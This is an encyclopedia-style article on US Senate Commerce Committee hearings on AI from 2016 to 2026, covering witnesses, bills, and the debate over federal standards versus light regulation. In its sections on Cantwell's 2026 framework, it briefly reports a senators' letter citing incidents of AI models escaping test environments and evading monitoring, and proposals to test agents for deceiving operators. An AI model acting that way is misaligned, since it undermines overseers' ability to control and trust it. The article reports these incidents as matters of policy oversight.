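# Senate Commerce Committee hearings on artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2026

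## The committee, its first AI hearing and the published record

The Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation is a standing committee of the United States Senate. It has questioned researchers, executives and officials about artificial intelligence (AI) in public hearings since 30 November 2016. A subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, held the first, "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", and spent most of it on open questions about how AI would affect jobs and the American lead over China. In 2023 and 2024, under a Democratic majority, the committee turned to federal rules. Cruz became chairman of the full committee in January 2025 and has since pressed for what he calls light-touch regulation, which relies on existing law and narrow new rules instead of requiring AI developers to get approval or meet general duties. Talks in 2026 on a bill about catastrophic risks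 from AI stalled. Democrats won the Senate that November, so a Democrat will take over as chair in January 2027.

### What the committee oversees and how it works

The Senate's standing rules give the Commerce Committee jurisdiction over interstate commerce, communications, transportation, civilian space, the oceans, consumer products, sports, and science and technology policy, including standards and measurement. The rules don't list AI, which comes before the committee mostly through the agencies it oversees. The committee's web page *Space, Science, and Competitiveness*, which the National Archives saved in January 2017, lists the main ones under Cruz's old subcommittee: the National Science Foundation, NASA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).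 The full committee also oversees the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The committee has to divide its time between AI and its other subjects. For June 2026, it announced hearings on near misses between aircraft, fisheries and college sports.

At a hearing, senators question invited witnesses in public but pass no laws. They amend bills and vote on sending them to the full Senate at a markup, which the committee's notices call an executive session. In July 2026, for example, a subcommittee heard four witnesses on science and standards on the 21st, and the Senate Commerce Committee had scheduled a markup of nominations and bills for the 22nd.

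The chairman, who is the senior majority-party senator on a committee or subcommittee, decides which hearings take place and invites the witnesses. The senior minority-party senator is the ranking member. Senate Rule XXVI lets the minority demand at least one day of testimony from witnesses it chooses, but the two parties' staffs usually agree on the witnesses beforehand, and the ranking member chooses some of them, often only one. The witness lists do not show who invited whom.

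A change of majority changes the hearings because the new chairman picks the subject and most of the witnesses. It affects the questioning much less. In September 2025 the committee had fifteen Republicans and thirteen Democrats, a margin that decides votes at a markup. But the Senate Commerce Committee's official transcript, *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), shows that eight of the fourteen senators who spoke at that month's subcommittee hearing were Democrats. The subcommittee's chairman, Ted Budd of North Carolina, thanked the ranking member, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin, for helping to get the hearing on the calendar.

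### The main AI hearings

| Date | Body and chair | Title | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Nov 2016 | Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness; Ted Cruz (R) | The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence | Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Steve Chien (NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory), Andrew Futreal (MD Anderson Cancer Center), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Andrew Moore (Carnegie Mellon) |
| 12 Dec 2017 | Subcommittee on Communications, Technology, Innovation, and the Internet; Roger Wicker (R) | Digital Decision-Making: The Building Blocks of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence | Cindy Bethel (Mississippi State), Daniel Castro (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation), Victoria Espinel (BSA, a software trade group), Edward Felten (Princeton), Dario Gil (IBM) |
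| 12 Sept 2023 | Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security; John Hickenlooper (D) | The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence | Victoria Espinel (BSA), Sam Gregory (WITNESS, a human rights group), Ramayya Krishnan (Carnegie Mellon), Rob Strayer (Information Technology Industry Council) |
| 11 July 2024 | Full committee; Maria Cantwell (D) | The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant | Ryan Calo (University of Washington), Amba Kak (AI Now Institute), Morgan Reed (The App Association), Udbhav Tiwari (Mozilla) |
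| 19 Nov 2024 | Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security; John Hickenlooper (D) | Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams | Justin Brookman (Consumer Reports), Hany Farid (UC Berkeley), Mounir Ibrahim (Truepic), Dorota Mani (mother of a deepfake victim) |
| 8 May 2025 | Full committee; Ted Cruz (R) | Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Lisa Su (AMD) |
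| 10 Sept 2025 | Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness; Ted Budd (R) | AI've Got a Plan: America's AI Action Plan | Michael Kratsios (OSTP) |
| 3 Mar 2026 | Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness; Ted Budd (R) | Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care | Demetri Giannikopoulos (Rad AI), Mark Muro (Brookings), Brittany Ng (Siemens), Damion Shelton (Agility Robotics) |
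| 21 July 2026 | Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness; Ted Budd (R) | Measuring What Matters: Science, Standards, and Strategic Competition | Robert Atkinson (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation), Walter Copan (Colorado School of Mines), Drew Endy (Hoover Institution), Julia Phillips (Oregon State) |
| 30 July 2026 | Subcommittee on Telecommunications and Media; Deb Fischer (R) | Intelligent Networks: Powering Artificial Intelligence and Transforming Communications | Bob Everson (Cisco), Asad Ramzanali (Vanderbilt), Jonathan Spalter (USTelecom, a trade group), Dan Watermeier (Nebraska Public Service Commission) |

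The table has a gap between 2017 and 2023 partly because the committee discussed algorithms in those years under the heading of social media, for example at a June 2019 subcommittee hearing on persuasive technology. The table also leaves out hearings on driverless cars and on nominations, where AI often comes up.

"Measuring What Matters" was held on Tuesday, 21 July 2026, according to the hearing page, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Measuring What Matters* (2026), and the cover of Copan's *Testimony of Dr. Walter G. Copan* (2026). One committee notice gave the date as Tuesday, 21 June, but 21 June was a Sunday. The advance notice for the 30 July hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Intelligent Networks* (2026), lists three witnesses, with a note that another might be added. The fourth was Ramzanali, whose written statement, *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), carries the hearing's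 title and date.

### The hearing of 30 November 2016

The subcommittee met on a Wednesday afternoon, seven weeks after OSTP had published a report on AI with 23 policy recommendations. The Senate Commerce Committee's notice, *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), described the hearing as a broad overview and listed five witnesses, subject to change. One of them, Futreal, seems not to have spoken. *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*, an account by the Computing Research Association (CRA), names only the other four, and Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials, also counted four. The committee did publish Futreal's written statement.

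Cruz's opening remarks were mainly about economic growth and rivalry with other countries. He cited a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035, then warned that China or Russia might take the lead in AI. He proposed no legislation, but said Congress and the subcommittee should "begin to learn" about the technology.

Every witness who spoke wanted more federal money for research. Brockman reported in *Statement of Greg Brockman* that the government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. He also cited the White House economist Jason Furman, who had pointed to evidence that the best level of spending on basic research is two to four times the actual level. Furman's multiple was for basic research in general, and Brockman applied it to AI. At the hearing he compared the government's $1 billion with $8 billion from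 the technology industry, according to Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016). According to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness*, Chien told senators that exploring the solar system needs AI and offers "no clear financial motive", which leaves the government to pay for it.

Moore (2016), in *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, made the most detailed requests on training. He described an international war for talent in which one graduate with expert AI training adds $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line, so universities were losing the professors who train new graduates. He suggested multi-year "star grants" for the top 100 researchers, more graduate fellowships and more computer science in schools. Brockman wanted the National Science Foundation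 to allow more competitive salaries on federal grants. For workers outside the field, Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, asked for retraining and a survey of the skills most in demand.

In *Testimony of Dr. Andy Futreal*, Futreal (2016) focused mainly on data. He wrote that hospitals kept patient records in systems built for billing that could not exchange information, and that the richest material was in dictated notes. He wanted hospitals to join clinical records with research data, under privacy safeguards, and medical schools to train doctors who could build such systems. He did not request money in his statement. Horvitz asked the government to open its own datasets to researchers where privacy and security allowed. Moore promoted an Open Knowledge Network, a public store of machine-readable facts that he compared to the early internet.

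On safety, the witnesses asked for research and dialogue. Moore called for a science of "safety, dependability, and trust", because the usual ways of verifying software do not fully apply to systems that keep learning. Horvitz suggested more specific methods, namely proofs that constrain what a system can do, real-time monitoring, fail-safe design borrowed from other kinds of engineering, and perhaps best practices for testing before release. Brockman wanted regular meetings between industry and a federal subcommittee on machine learning. He also wanted the government to measure and forecast progress in AI so that officials could tell it from hype. Both he and Horvitz cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs the AI company Anthropic.

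The witnesses rarely asked for binding rules. Horvitz thought that "more formal industry standards" might make sense one day if they did not impede innovation. Moore asked for "smart regulations", mainly so that products could reach the market. He wrote that without progress on regulation, American inventions would take root abroad.

Witnesses mostly answered senators' questions about China by talking about research. Brockman agreed that the American lead was not a monopoly and noted that Chinese teams had won the top categories of that year's main image-recognition contest. But he wanted to keep publishing basic research openly, even though China could read it, and to compete on products. He argued that openness had drawn the world's researchers to the United States and had led the Chinese company Baidu to open laboratories there. His position was in tension with the worry Cruz had raised,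 but the accounts of the hearing do not show anyone pressing Brockman on it. John Thune of South Dakota, then chairman of the full committee, asked how to win the war for talent. Moore said that it began in middle school, with mathematics and science.

Riley reports in *Congress Wonders What'll Happen When the Robots Take Our Jobs* that Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, asked what to do if a whole occupation suddenly disappeared, and added that truck drivers might not want to retrain for computer work. The ranking member, Gary Peters of Michigan, also spoke about workers left behind. Horvitz answered by pointing to retraining. Moore said he found it interesting that people worried about jobs when there was such a shortage of trained AI specialists, which barely addressed Nelson's concern. Moore's written statement addresses it more directly, saying that workers would not need a computer science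 degree and describing AI tutoring for specific jobs.

Cruz raised the dangers half in jest, asking when Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, would go online, and whether the entrepreneur Elon Musk was right that building AI was "summoning the demon". The panel saw no imminent threat. Moore called the systems of the day "idiot savants", good only at searching where people had told them to look. The Register reported that Brockman put general AI ten to a hundred years away. All the panelists still said that work on safety and ethics should begin at once. Horvitz told senators that legal responsibility for a machine's mistakes was unsettled.

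### Was it the first?

Cruz said at the hearing that it was the first congressional hearing on AI. His office's press release, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the claim in its headline, but its text makes the narrower claim that the hearing was the first "focused solely" on AI. In press coverage, Riley repeated Cruz's claim as fact, The Register said only that the hearing was the first in the Senate, and Route Fifty qualified the claim with "billed as".

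The wide version of the claim is doubtful. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Hands off* (2016) records a hearing on driverless cars that the full committee held eight months earlier, and a driverless car is an AI system by any ordinary definition. *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016) records a May 2016 hearing by the Joint Economic Committee, whose listed members include Cruz. Neither title contains the words "artificial intelligence", so neither hearing contradicts the narrow version. Proving that version would require searching decades of printed hearings, and neither Cruz's office nor the press accounts mention such a search.

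### Counting witnesses by employer

The proportion of company witnesses on the 2016 panel is uncertain. The usual count is two out of five in 2016, from OpenAI and Microsoft, and four out of four in May 2025, all of them senior executives. But Brockman told senators that OpenAI was a non-profit, which leaves Microsoft as the only commercial employer on the 2016 list, and if Futreal did not attend, that panel had four witnesses.

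Cruz presided both times under a Republican majority, so a change in party control cannot explain the contrast. Not all of his party's recent panels resemble the one in May 2025, and none of the witnesses on 21 July 2026 came from a company. Companies supplied eight of the seventeen witnesses at the five hearings since January 2025, compared with two of twelve (Mozilla and Truepic) at the three hearings that Democrats ran in 2023 and 2024. Including trade associations, which speak for companies, narrows the difference to nine of seventeen against five of twelve. With panels this small, a single invitation changes the result.

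A count of this kind shows whom a chairman thought worth hearing in public, but it indicates little about what the witnesses wanted. Horvitz, the Microsoft employee, gave the subcommittee in 2016 a long list of AI's risks, with sections on bias, covert manipulation and attacks on training data. Moore came from a university but had been a vice president at Google. A count also cannot show which party invited whom, because the lists do not separate the chairman's guests from the ranking member's.

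### Where to find the testimony

The committee's page for each hearing has the written statements and the video, normally by the day of the hearing, because witnesses are asked under Senate rules to file their statements a day ahead. The official transcript appears later on GovInfo, the site of the US Government Publishing Office. It includes the spoken exchanges, letters from outside groups, the written questions that senators send to witnesses after a hearing (called questions for the record), and the witnesses' answers.

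Official hearing transcripts take widely varying amounts of time to appear. The transcript of the December 2017 hearing, *Digital Decision-Making* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2019), bears a typesetter's stamp of 7 August 2019, almost twenty months after the hearing. The PDF for the 10 September 2025 hearing, *AI've Got a Plan* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), is stamped 9 February 2026, five months after the hearing. A library catalogue entry for *The dawn of artificial intelligence* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2017) gives 2017 as the publication year for the 2016 hearing. Unofficial transcripts can appear sooner. Tech Policy Press published *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), which covers the May 2025 hearing, the next day.

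Kratsios, the only witness in September 2025, is a good example for tracing one person's testimony. The date and title in the table lead to the hearing page, which has his statement and the video. Searching GovInfo for the same title, or for the number S. Hrg. 119-284, brings up the transcript. Its contents page lists his prepared statement at page 8, each senator's questioning under that senator's name, and his written answers to five senators from page 48. A search for his name alone also turns up Kratsios (2025), in *Republican Questions for the Record*, from his nomination hearing that February. In it, Thune asks him how he would approach AI regulation. The committee posted those answers on its own site, so for nominees it is worth checking there before GovInfo.

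Older statements are harder to reach directly because the committee stored them under file names that are strings of letters and digits. Muro's statement of March 2026 has such a name, but by July the file names for Copan's and Ramzanali's statements included the witness's name, so the committee changed its system between those months. Links in old news stories may no longer work, and searching for a statement's exact title is more reliable. Some witnesses keep copies, as Horvitz does on his website, and the National Archives' saved pages still list the 2016 hearing.

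The documents contain minor errors. Cantwell's office published her questions from 30 July 2026 as *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (Cantwell, 2026), but the file name is dated 30 June. The official transcript of September 2025 introduces Baldwin as a senator from Minnesota, a few pages after correctly listing her under Wisconsin.

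## The case for federal rules and standards

Witnesses at the 2016 hearing asked mostly for research money, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, sent the committee a written statement asking for more accountability. According to its *Congress to Examine Artificial Intelligence* (2016), EPIC urged senators to support "algorithmic transparency", the principle that people should be able to find out how a program reaches decisions about them. Supporters of federal duties on AI developers have since made a fuller case at four hearings. They say that AI already harms people, that buyers cannot judge systems they cannot inspect, and that common standards help American companies trade abroad.

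### Decisions nobody can explain

EPIC wrote again before the December 2017 hearing, warning senators that many organizations were making decisions with opaque techniques they did not themselves understand (EPIC, 2017). This complaint was broader than one about trade secrets, because an organization that does not understand its own technique cannot explain its decision even to a court.

Roger Wicker's subcommittee heard five witnesses that day: Cindy Bethel, Daniel Castro, Victoria Espinel, Edward Felten and Dario Gil. The ranking member, Brian Schatz of Hawaii, made one of the firmest calls for federal action. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, he said the government should not buy or use an AI system it cannot explain, especially one that makes decisions about citizens' lives. He gave two examples of software getting around existing law. Employers are not allowed to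 ask applicants about their religion, marital status or race, but a program that mines social media might infer all three. Judges are not allowed to base a sentence on whether the defendant has relatives in jail, but an algorithm can use that fact to calculate a risk score for the court.

Schatz planned a bill to create an independent federal commission on AI, which would coordinate the sixteen or more agencies involved and consider such ethical questions. He also conceded that many existing laws "work just fine when it comes to AI". Espinel, who runs the software trade group BSA, asked for much less. She wanted Congress to open government data, pay for research and train workers, and she called an early AI bill by Maria Cantwell of Washington, Todd Young of Indiana and Ed Markey of Massachusetts "a good step".

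### An industry group asks for a law

Espinel testified again in September 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, and this time told John Hickenlooper's subcommittee, "Do not wait", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). BSA had published its own guide to reducing bias in 2021, but she now wrote that such guides "are not enough, and legislation is needed".

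Espinel's proposal covered high-risk uses, meaning systems that determine whether a person can get housing, a job, credit, education, health care or insurance. Companies would have to run a risk management program, carry out an impact assessment every year and publicly certify that they had done both. In an impact assessment, a company identifies the risks of a system, estimates the harm they could do and records what it has done to reduce them. Espinel wanted separate duties for developers and for the companies that use their products. A software company can describe its training data, for example, but only the bank that bought the system knows how its staff use it in loan decisions and what customers complain about.

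She supported the proposal with a study of an algorithm hospitals used to identify patients who needed urgent care. The algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients because it used past health spending as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients had historically had less access to care. The study is good evidence for the arguments about both harm and inspection. Because the algorithm worked as designed, a hospital looking only at the scores was unlikely to notice the fault.

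Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University wanted outside auditors to check companies' AI systems, whereas Espinel would have let companies certify themselves. He told senators that leading vendors would not disclose where their training data came from or how they had trained their models. He said Congress should require standard documentation of training data, which he compared to "nutrition labels". It would list the sources, the developer's rights to use them and the checks for bias, and an auditor would verify it as auditors verify a company's accounts. He also wanted NIST to write standards for health care, recruiting and criminal justice, and an auditor to test each system against them before it was used.

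Krishnan also proposed a federal response team for AI failures, based on the Computer Emergency Response Team. The government set up that earlier team after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the internet in 1988. The new team would catalog incidents, record vulnerabilities and test AI models.

Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS listed harms that were already happening: fake sexual images of women, phone scams with simulated voices, and people dismissing real footage as AI-generated. He thought it unreasonable to expect consumers to spot a good fake. He wanted everyone in the "pipeline" to share responsibility, from the developers of the underlying models to the platforms that spread the content.

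Gregory and Krishnan differed on the remedy. Krishnan wanted Congress to require watermarks on all content produced by AI models, and a tool for detecting them. But he admitted in his written statement that watermarking AI-generated text remained a challenge, so developers of text models could not have complied reliably at the time. Gregory warned that visible watermarks are easy to remove. He also opposed any labeling system that recorded who had made an image, since an authoritarian government could use it to find journalists and activists. The fourth witness, Rob Strayer, represented another technology trade group.

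The two parties' positions were close at this hearing. The ranking member, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, warned against slowing American companies while China pressed ahead, but she agreed with Hickenlooper and Cantwell that Congress needed to pass a national privacy law. Hickenlooper took up the idea of outside auditors in a speech the following February, saying Congress could not let an industry with so many unknowns "police itself" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Hickenlooper Proposes AI Auditing Standards, Calls for Protecting Consumer Data, Increasing Transparency*, 2024).

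### Privacy and fraud in 2024

Cantwell, who then chaired the full committee, held a hearing in July 2024 to argue that AI made a privacy law urgent. Ryan Calo, Amba Kak, Udbhav Tiwari and Morgan Reed testified. She opened with cases from the previous few years, which appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025). A Seattle man's car insurance went up 21 percent after his Chevrolet sent details of his driving to data brokers, who passed them to his insurer. Researchers at Duke University found data about military personnel on sale for as little as 12 cents. A nonprofit suicide hotline shared its conversations with a for-profit affiliate, which used them to train an AI product.

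Only the hotline case clearly involves AI, while the other two are about the older trade in personal data. Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, explained why AI makes that trade more dangerous. Many privacy laws protect only sensitive information, but AI can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. He cited a study that identified postpartum depression from parents' Twitter activity with 83 percent accuracy. He therefore wanted the law to treat inferring a sensitive fact the same as collecting it. He also asked for data minimization rules, which would require companies to limit the data they collect and keep.

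Kak, of the AI Now Institute, told the committee that "data privacy regulation is AI regulation". Her testimony centered on data minimization, which would require companies to justify what data they collected, what they used it for and how long they kept it.

Hickenlooper chaired another hearing in November, this one on fraud. A year earlier, Cantwell had told his subcommittee about a family in Pierce County, Washington, whose daughter's voice a scammer had copied with AI. The caller said she had been in a car accident and that a man would hurt her unless the family wired $10,000. At the November hearing, Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports asked for stronger enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission and clear legal duties for companies whose tools make fraud easy. Dorota Mani, whose teenage daughter had been the target of fake nude images, backed a bill to force platforms to take such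 pictures down. Mounir Ibrahim recommended standards for recording where an image came from. His employer, Truepic, sells technology for this purpose. Hany Farid also testified.

### Standards and trade

The trade argument has less evidence behind it than the argument about harm. In 2023 Espinel pointed out that the European Union was about to finish its AI Act and that Japan was leading a G7 effort to agree on common standards. She argued that the United States would have more influence over the result if it had its own law. This is a prediction about diplomacy, not evidence that American companies were losing sales.

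Calo told senators in 2024 that the EU refused to certify American privacy protection as "adequate" and did not let consumer data flow freely across the Atlantic. This was only partly right. Since July 2023 the European Commission has accepted the protection offered by American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, so data can flow to them, but it has not certified the country as a whole. Cantwell returned to standards and exports when she questioned company executives in May 2025.

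### The July 2024 markup

Getting bills to a vote was hard even for a chair who wanted rules. Axios (2024) reported that the committee had already canceled many markups of AI and privacy bills by early July. After the privacy hearing Cantwell told reporters, according to Axios, that she wanted to mark up the American Privacy Rights Act and some AI bills at the end of the month. The committee met on 31 July and approved a group of AI bills, but the privacy act was not among them. The main ones were:

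| Bill | What it would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Set up an AI Safety Institute at NIST to develop voluntary standards and tests | Expired in January 2025 |
| VET AI Act | Have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside auditors of AI | Expired in January 2025 |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Require reports and risk assessments for some high-stakes uses of AI | Expired in January 2025 |
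| CREATE AI Act | Give researchers shared access to computing power and data | Expired in January 2025 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Make it a crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent, and require platforms to remove them | Reintroduced and signed into law in May 2025 |

Four of these bills never got a vote in the full Senate, and bills expire when a Congress ends. Much of what the committee approved was voluntary. The main exception was the Accountability Act, sponsored by Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

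Cruz, then the ranking member, had set out his objections at the hearing on 11 July. He said that many of the AI proposals in Congress would protect big companies through "supposedly optional best practices or guidance", which describes the two NIST bills fairly well. He said that officials' talk of bias and discrimination in algorithms was "code for speech police". He wanted Congress to set a national privacy standard, but he thought the American Privacy Rights Act gave too much power to the Federal Trade Commission. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, noted that many senators at the hearing expressed broad support for the act and that Cruz did not.

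He had written the TAKE IT DOWN Act with Klobuchar and called it "a tailored solution to a real problem". It is the only bill in the table that became law. It imposes a binding duty on platforms but not on the companies that develop AI models.

### Cantwell's framework of October 2026

Cantwell, now the ranking member, published a much more demanding plan on 7 October 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists six principles for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and for AI more widely:

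- enforceable federal safety standards
- continuous testing, review and auditing
- transparency and accountability, through disclosure, oversight and consequences
- partnerships between government and industry for the public good
- protection for children, support for workers and human oversight of important decisions
- international cooperation on common standards, led by the United States

NIST would write the standards and update them regularly. The standards would have to address AI-enabled cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; AI that improves itself; and AI agents that escape secure test environments. A developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that the model met the standards.

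The government would do some of the testing itself. A committee aide told Roll Call that checking whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Outside testers might be better placed to check whether agents deceive their operators. Developers would also have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents. The plan has no legislative text, and the aide said later discussions would settle the penalties, which could be civil or criminal.

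In 2024 Cantwell asked for the privacy act and for the COPIED Act, a bill with Blackburn on watermarks and creators' control over their work. Her AI standards bill that year called for voluntary standards, and early in 2026 she was still co-sponsoring a bill by Young under which NIST would develop voluntary testing standards. By October she wanted the standards to be compulsory, and she stressed the dangers of weapons and loss of control where she had earlier stressed scams and data brokers. None of the six principles mentions privacy. Krishnan had proposed a similar design to the committee in 2023, with NIST standards and an audit before use. He meant it for systems used in fields such as hiring and health care, whereas Cantwell applies it to the most powerful models whatever their use.

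A White House pledge signed a week earlier helps to explain the change. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the pledge, which includes independent audits. The companies had therefore accepted audits in principle, and Cantwell's plan would require them by law.

Cantwell had support for part of this from Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. In a 13 October letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, the two senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. They did not say how many of these incidents had done damage. They asked the administration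 to work faster on standards, expand federal testing and provide enough money for NIST's AI center.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepted that a federal framework could help consumers and industry. But he argued that it would have to override state laws, because rules that differ from state to state are costly and confusing.

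### Would duties favor large companies and freeze the technology?

Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued against early rules in 2017. He wrote that requiring proof that a technology is safe before anyone may use it would hold back progress because of "speculative concerns", and that regulators should deal with problems as they appear. He expected competition to correct many of these problems, since a lender whose algorithm turned away minority applicants with good credit would lose them to a rival. Cruz said in 2024 that only big technology companies, with their "armies of lawyers and lobbyists", can cope with heavy regulation.

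Espinel answered the worry that rules would freeze technology by proposing that the law require assessments rather than fixed technical requirements, which she wrote "can rapidly become outdated". A company can repeat an assessment each time its system changes. The law would not cover low-risk uses, such as filling in forms. Her hospital example also weakens Castro's point about competition, because a patient whom an algorithm has ranked too low will probably never find out, while a rejected borrower knows to try another bank.

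Calo argued that the lack of rules was holding back innovation: "What is the point of American innovation if no one trusts our inventions?" He cited a Pew survey in which 81 percent of Americans assumed that AI companies would use their information in ways that made them uncomfortable. But the survey measured expectations, and many people use products they distrust. He also credited a 2003 federal law with saving email from spam, although spam filters probably did more.

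Kak turned around Cruz's argument about large companies, saying that the biggest firms already hold the most personal data and, without limits on its use, would move smoothly from "surveillance monopolies to AI monopolies". Cantwell similarly argued that companies that protect privacy lose out to those that don't. This is a good reply on data, but it doesn't address the cost of paperwork. Espinel's support doesn't settle that either, because BSA's members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, which can afford an annual assessment much more easily than a start-up can.

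Cantwell's 2026 plan would probably do less harm to small companies, because few of them can afford to train a frontier model. Small companies that release open-source models are the most likely exception, and she proposes specialized standards for them. Delay is a more serious problem for this plan than for anything she backed in 2024, because a shortage of qualified auditors would be enough to hold up a release.

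## The case for light regulation

Supporters of light regulation, too, worry most about delay. Ted Cruz made their case at two hearings in 2025, and that September he introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. He cites the history of the internet, the burden that approval would place on small firms, the reach of existing law and the danger of losing to China.

### The argument

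Cruz told the committee in May 2025 that Washington's regulation of the early internet had been "intentionally and decisively light touch", according to Lima-Strong's transcript. He cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and a 1998 ban on internet taxes, which he described as a ten-year ban. It first ran for three years, and Congress later extended it. He said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, and that the American one was now more than 50 percent larger because of technology and shale oil and gas.

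Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, accepts that this history matters but finds it incomplete. In those years the government also brought an antitrust case against Microsoft, and Congress passed a children's online privacy law. Most major European technology rules came after American companies were already dominant, so they cannot fully explain the gap, though earlier rules such as a 2002 privacy directive played a part. Kraus thinks Cruz has a stronger point about Europe's 27 national rulebooks, which make it hard for a company to expand. But that point supports having one set of rules and has little bearing on how strict they should be.

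Supporters of light regulation argue that rules burden small firms most, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over many products, while a start-up may run out of money waiting for approval. At a hearing in May, Cruz warned that state bills modeled on President Biden's AI order would load start-ups with compliance costs. None of the four witnesses ran a small firm, and the best example of delay came from a large one. Sam Altman said OpenAI's staff joke about great new products being "not available in the EU" because of the long process there before a release.

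In September, Cruz said, "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI." He said judges already apply consumer protection, contract, negligence and copyright law to AI cases. Existing law works best when victims know that AI has harmed them. The patients in Victoria Espinel's hospital example, whom an algorithm ranked too low, had no obvious reason to sue.

On China, Cruz warned of a world order "built on surveillance and coercion". Brad Smith of Microsoft said the United States could lose its lead if the rest of the world adopts Chinese technology. About 18 percent of the world's people live in China and 4 percent in the United States, which leaves 78 percent elsewhere. The first supplier to reach them would be hard to displace, he said, as the Chinese company Huawei showed with 5G networks. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, added that models reflect their makers' values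 on privacy, speech and religion, and he used this to argue for American standards as well as restraint in regulation.

### "Winning the AI Race", 8 May 2025

Cruz opened the hearing by offering a choice between entrepreneurial freedom and the "command and control policies of Europe". He attacked Biden's order, which he said had laid the groundwork for audits and certifications. He was almost as critical of milder ideas, such as testing for discrimination and official guidance on best practices, and said many companies had "foolishly" supported them. He also promised a bill to create a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that temporarily waives chosen rules for a company.

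The four executives spent more time on electricity and construction than on AI rules.

| Witness | Energy and permits | Chips and supply chain | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Much more power, probably from natural gas at first and nuclear later; quicker permits | Chips, network equipment and servers made in the United States | One light federal framework; legal clarity on training models |
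| Lisa Su, AMD | More power for chip plants and data centers | More domestic manufacturing, including packaging and testing; simple export rules | A consistent federal approach |
| Michael Intrator, CoreWeave | Permit reform for very large sites and their power supply | Secure supply chains; access to foreign markets | The same rules in every jurisdiction |
| Brad Smith, Microsoft | Faster federal wetlands permits; more electricians | Exports of advanced chips to secure, trusted data centers | No approval before release; a light American model that other countries could adopt |

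Smith gave the most precise example of regulatory delay, which concerned federal permitting rather than AI law. He said Microsoft can usually get state and local permits for a data center in six to nine months, but the federal wetlands permit takes 18 to 24 months. Intrator, whose company rents out computing power for AI, called permitting "excruciating". He also feared building a data center in a state that later passed rules preventing the company from fully using it.

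Some of the requests were for more government action. Smith wanted federal money for basic research, as the witnesses in 2016 had, and Su wanted more skilled immigration. Smith also told Young that the United States could not influence other countries' rules by doing nothing. (The transcript prints Young's questions under Cruz's name.) Senators from both parties pressed the witnesses on household electricity bills. Smith answered that Microsoft had proposed paying a higher rate at a large site in Wisconsin to fund grid improvements.

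Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style approval before release, so Cruz was arguing partly against a plan that nobody at the hearing was proposing. Seventeen months later, Maria Cantwell proposed something close to it, an independent audit that developers of the most powerful models would have to pass before releasing them.

### What changed in Altman's position

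Altman himself had called for an approval requirement two years earlier. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to take licenses away. He also wanted safety standards covering dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself, and independent audits to check whether models met them.

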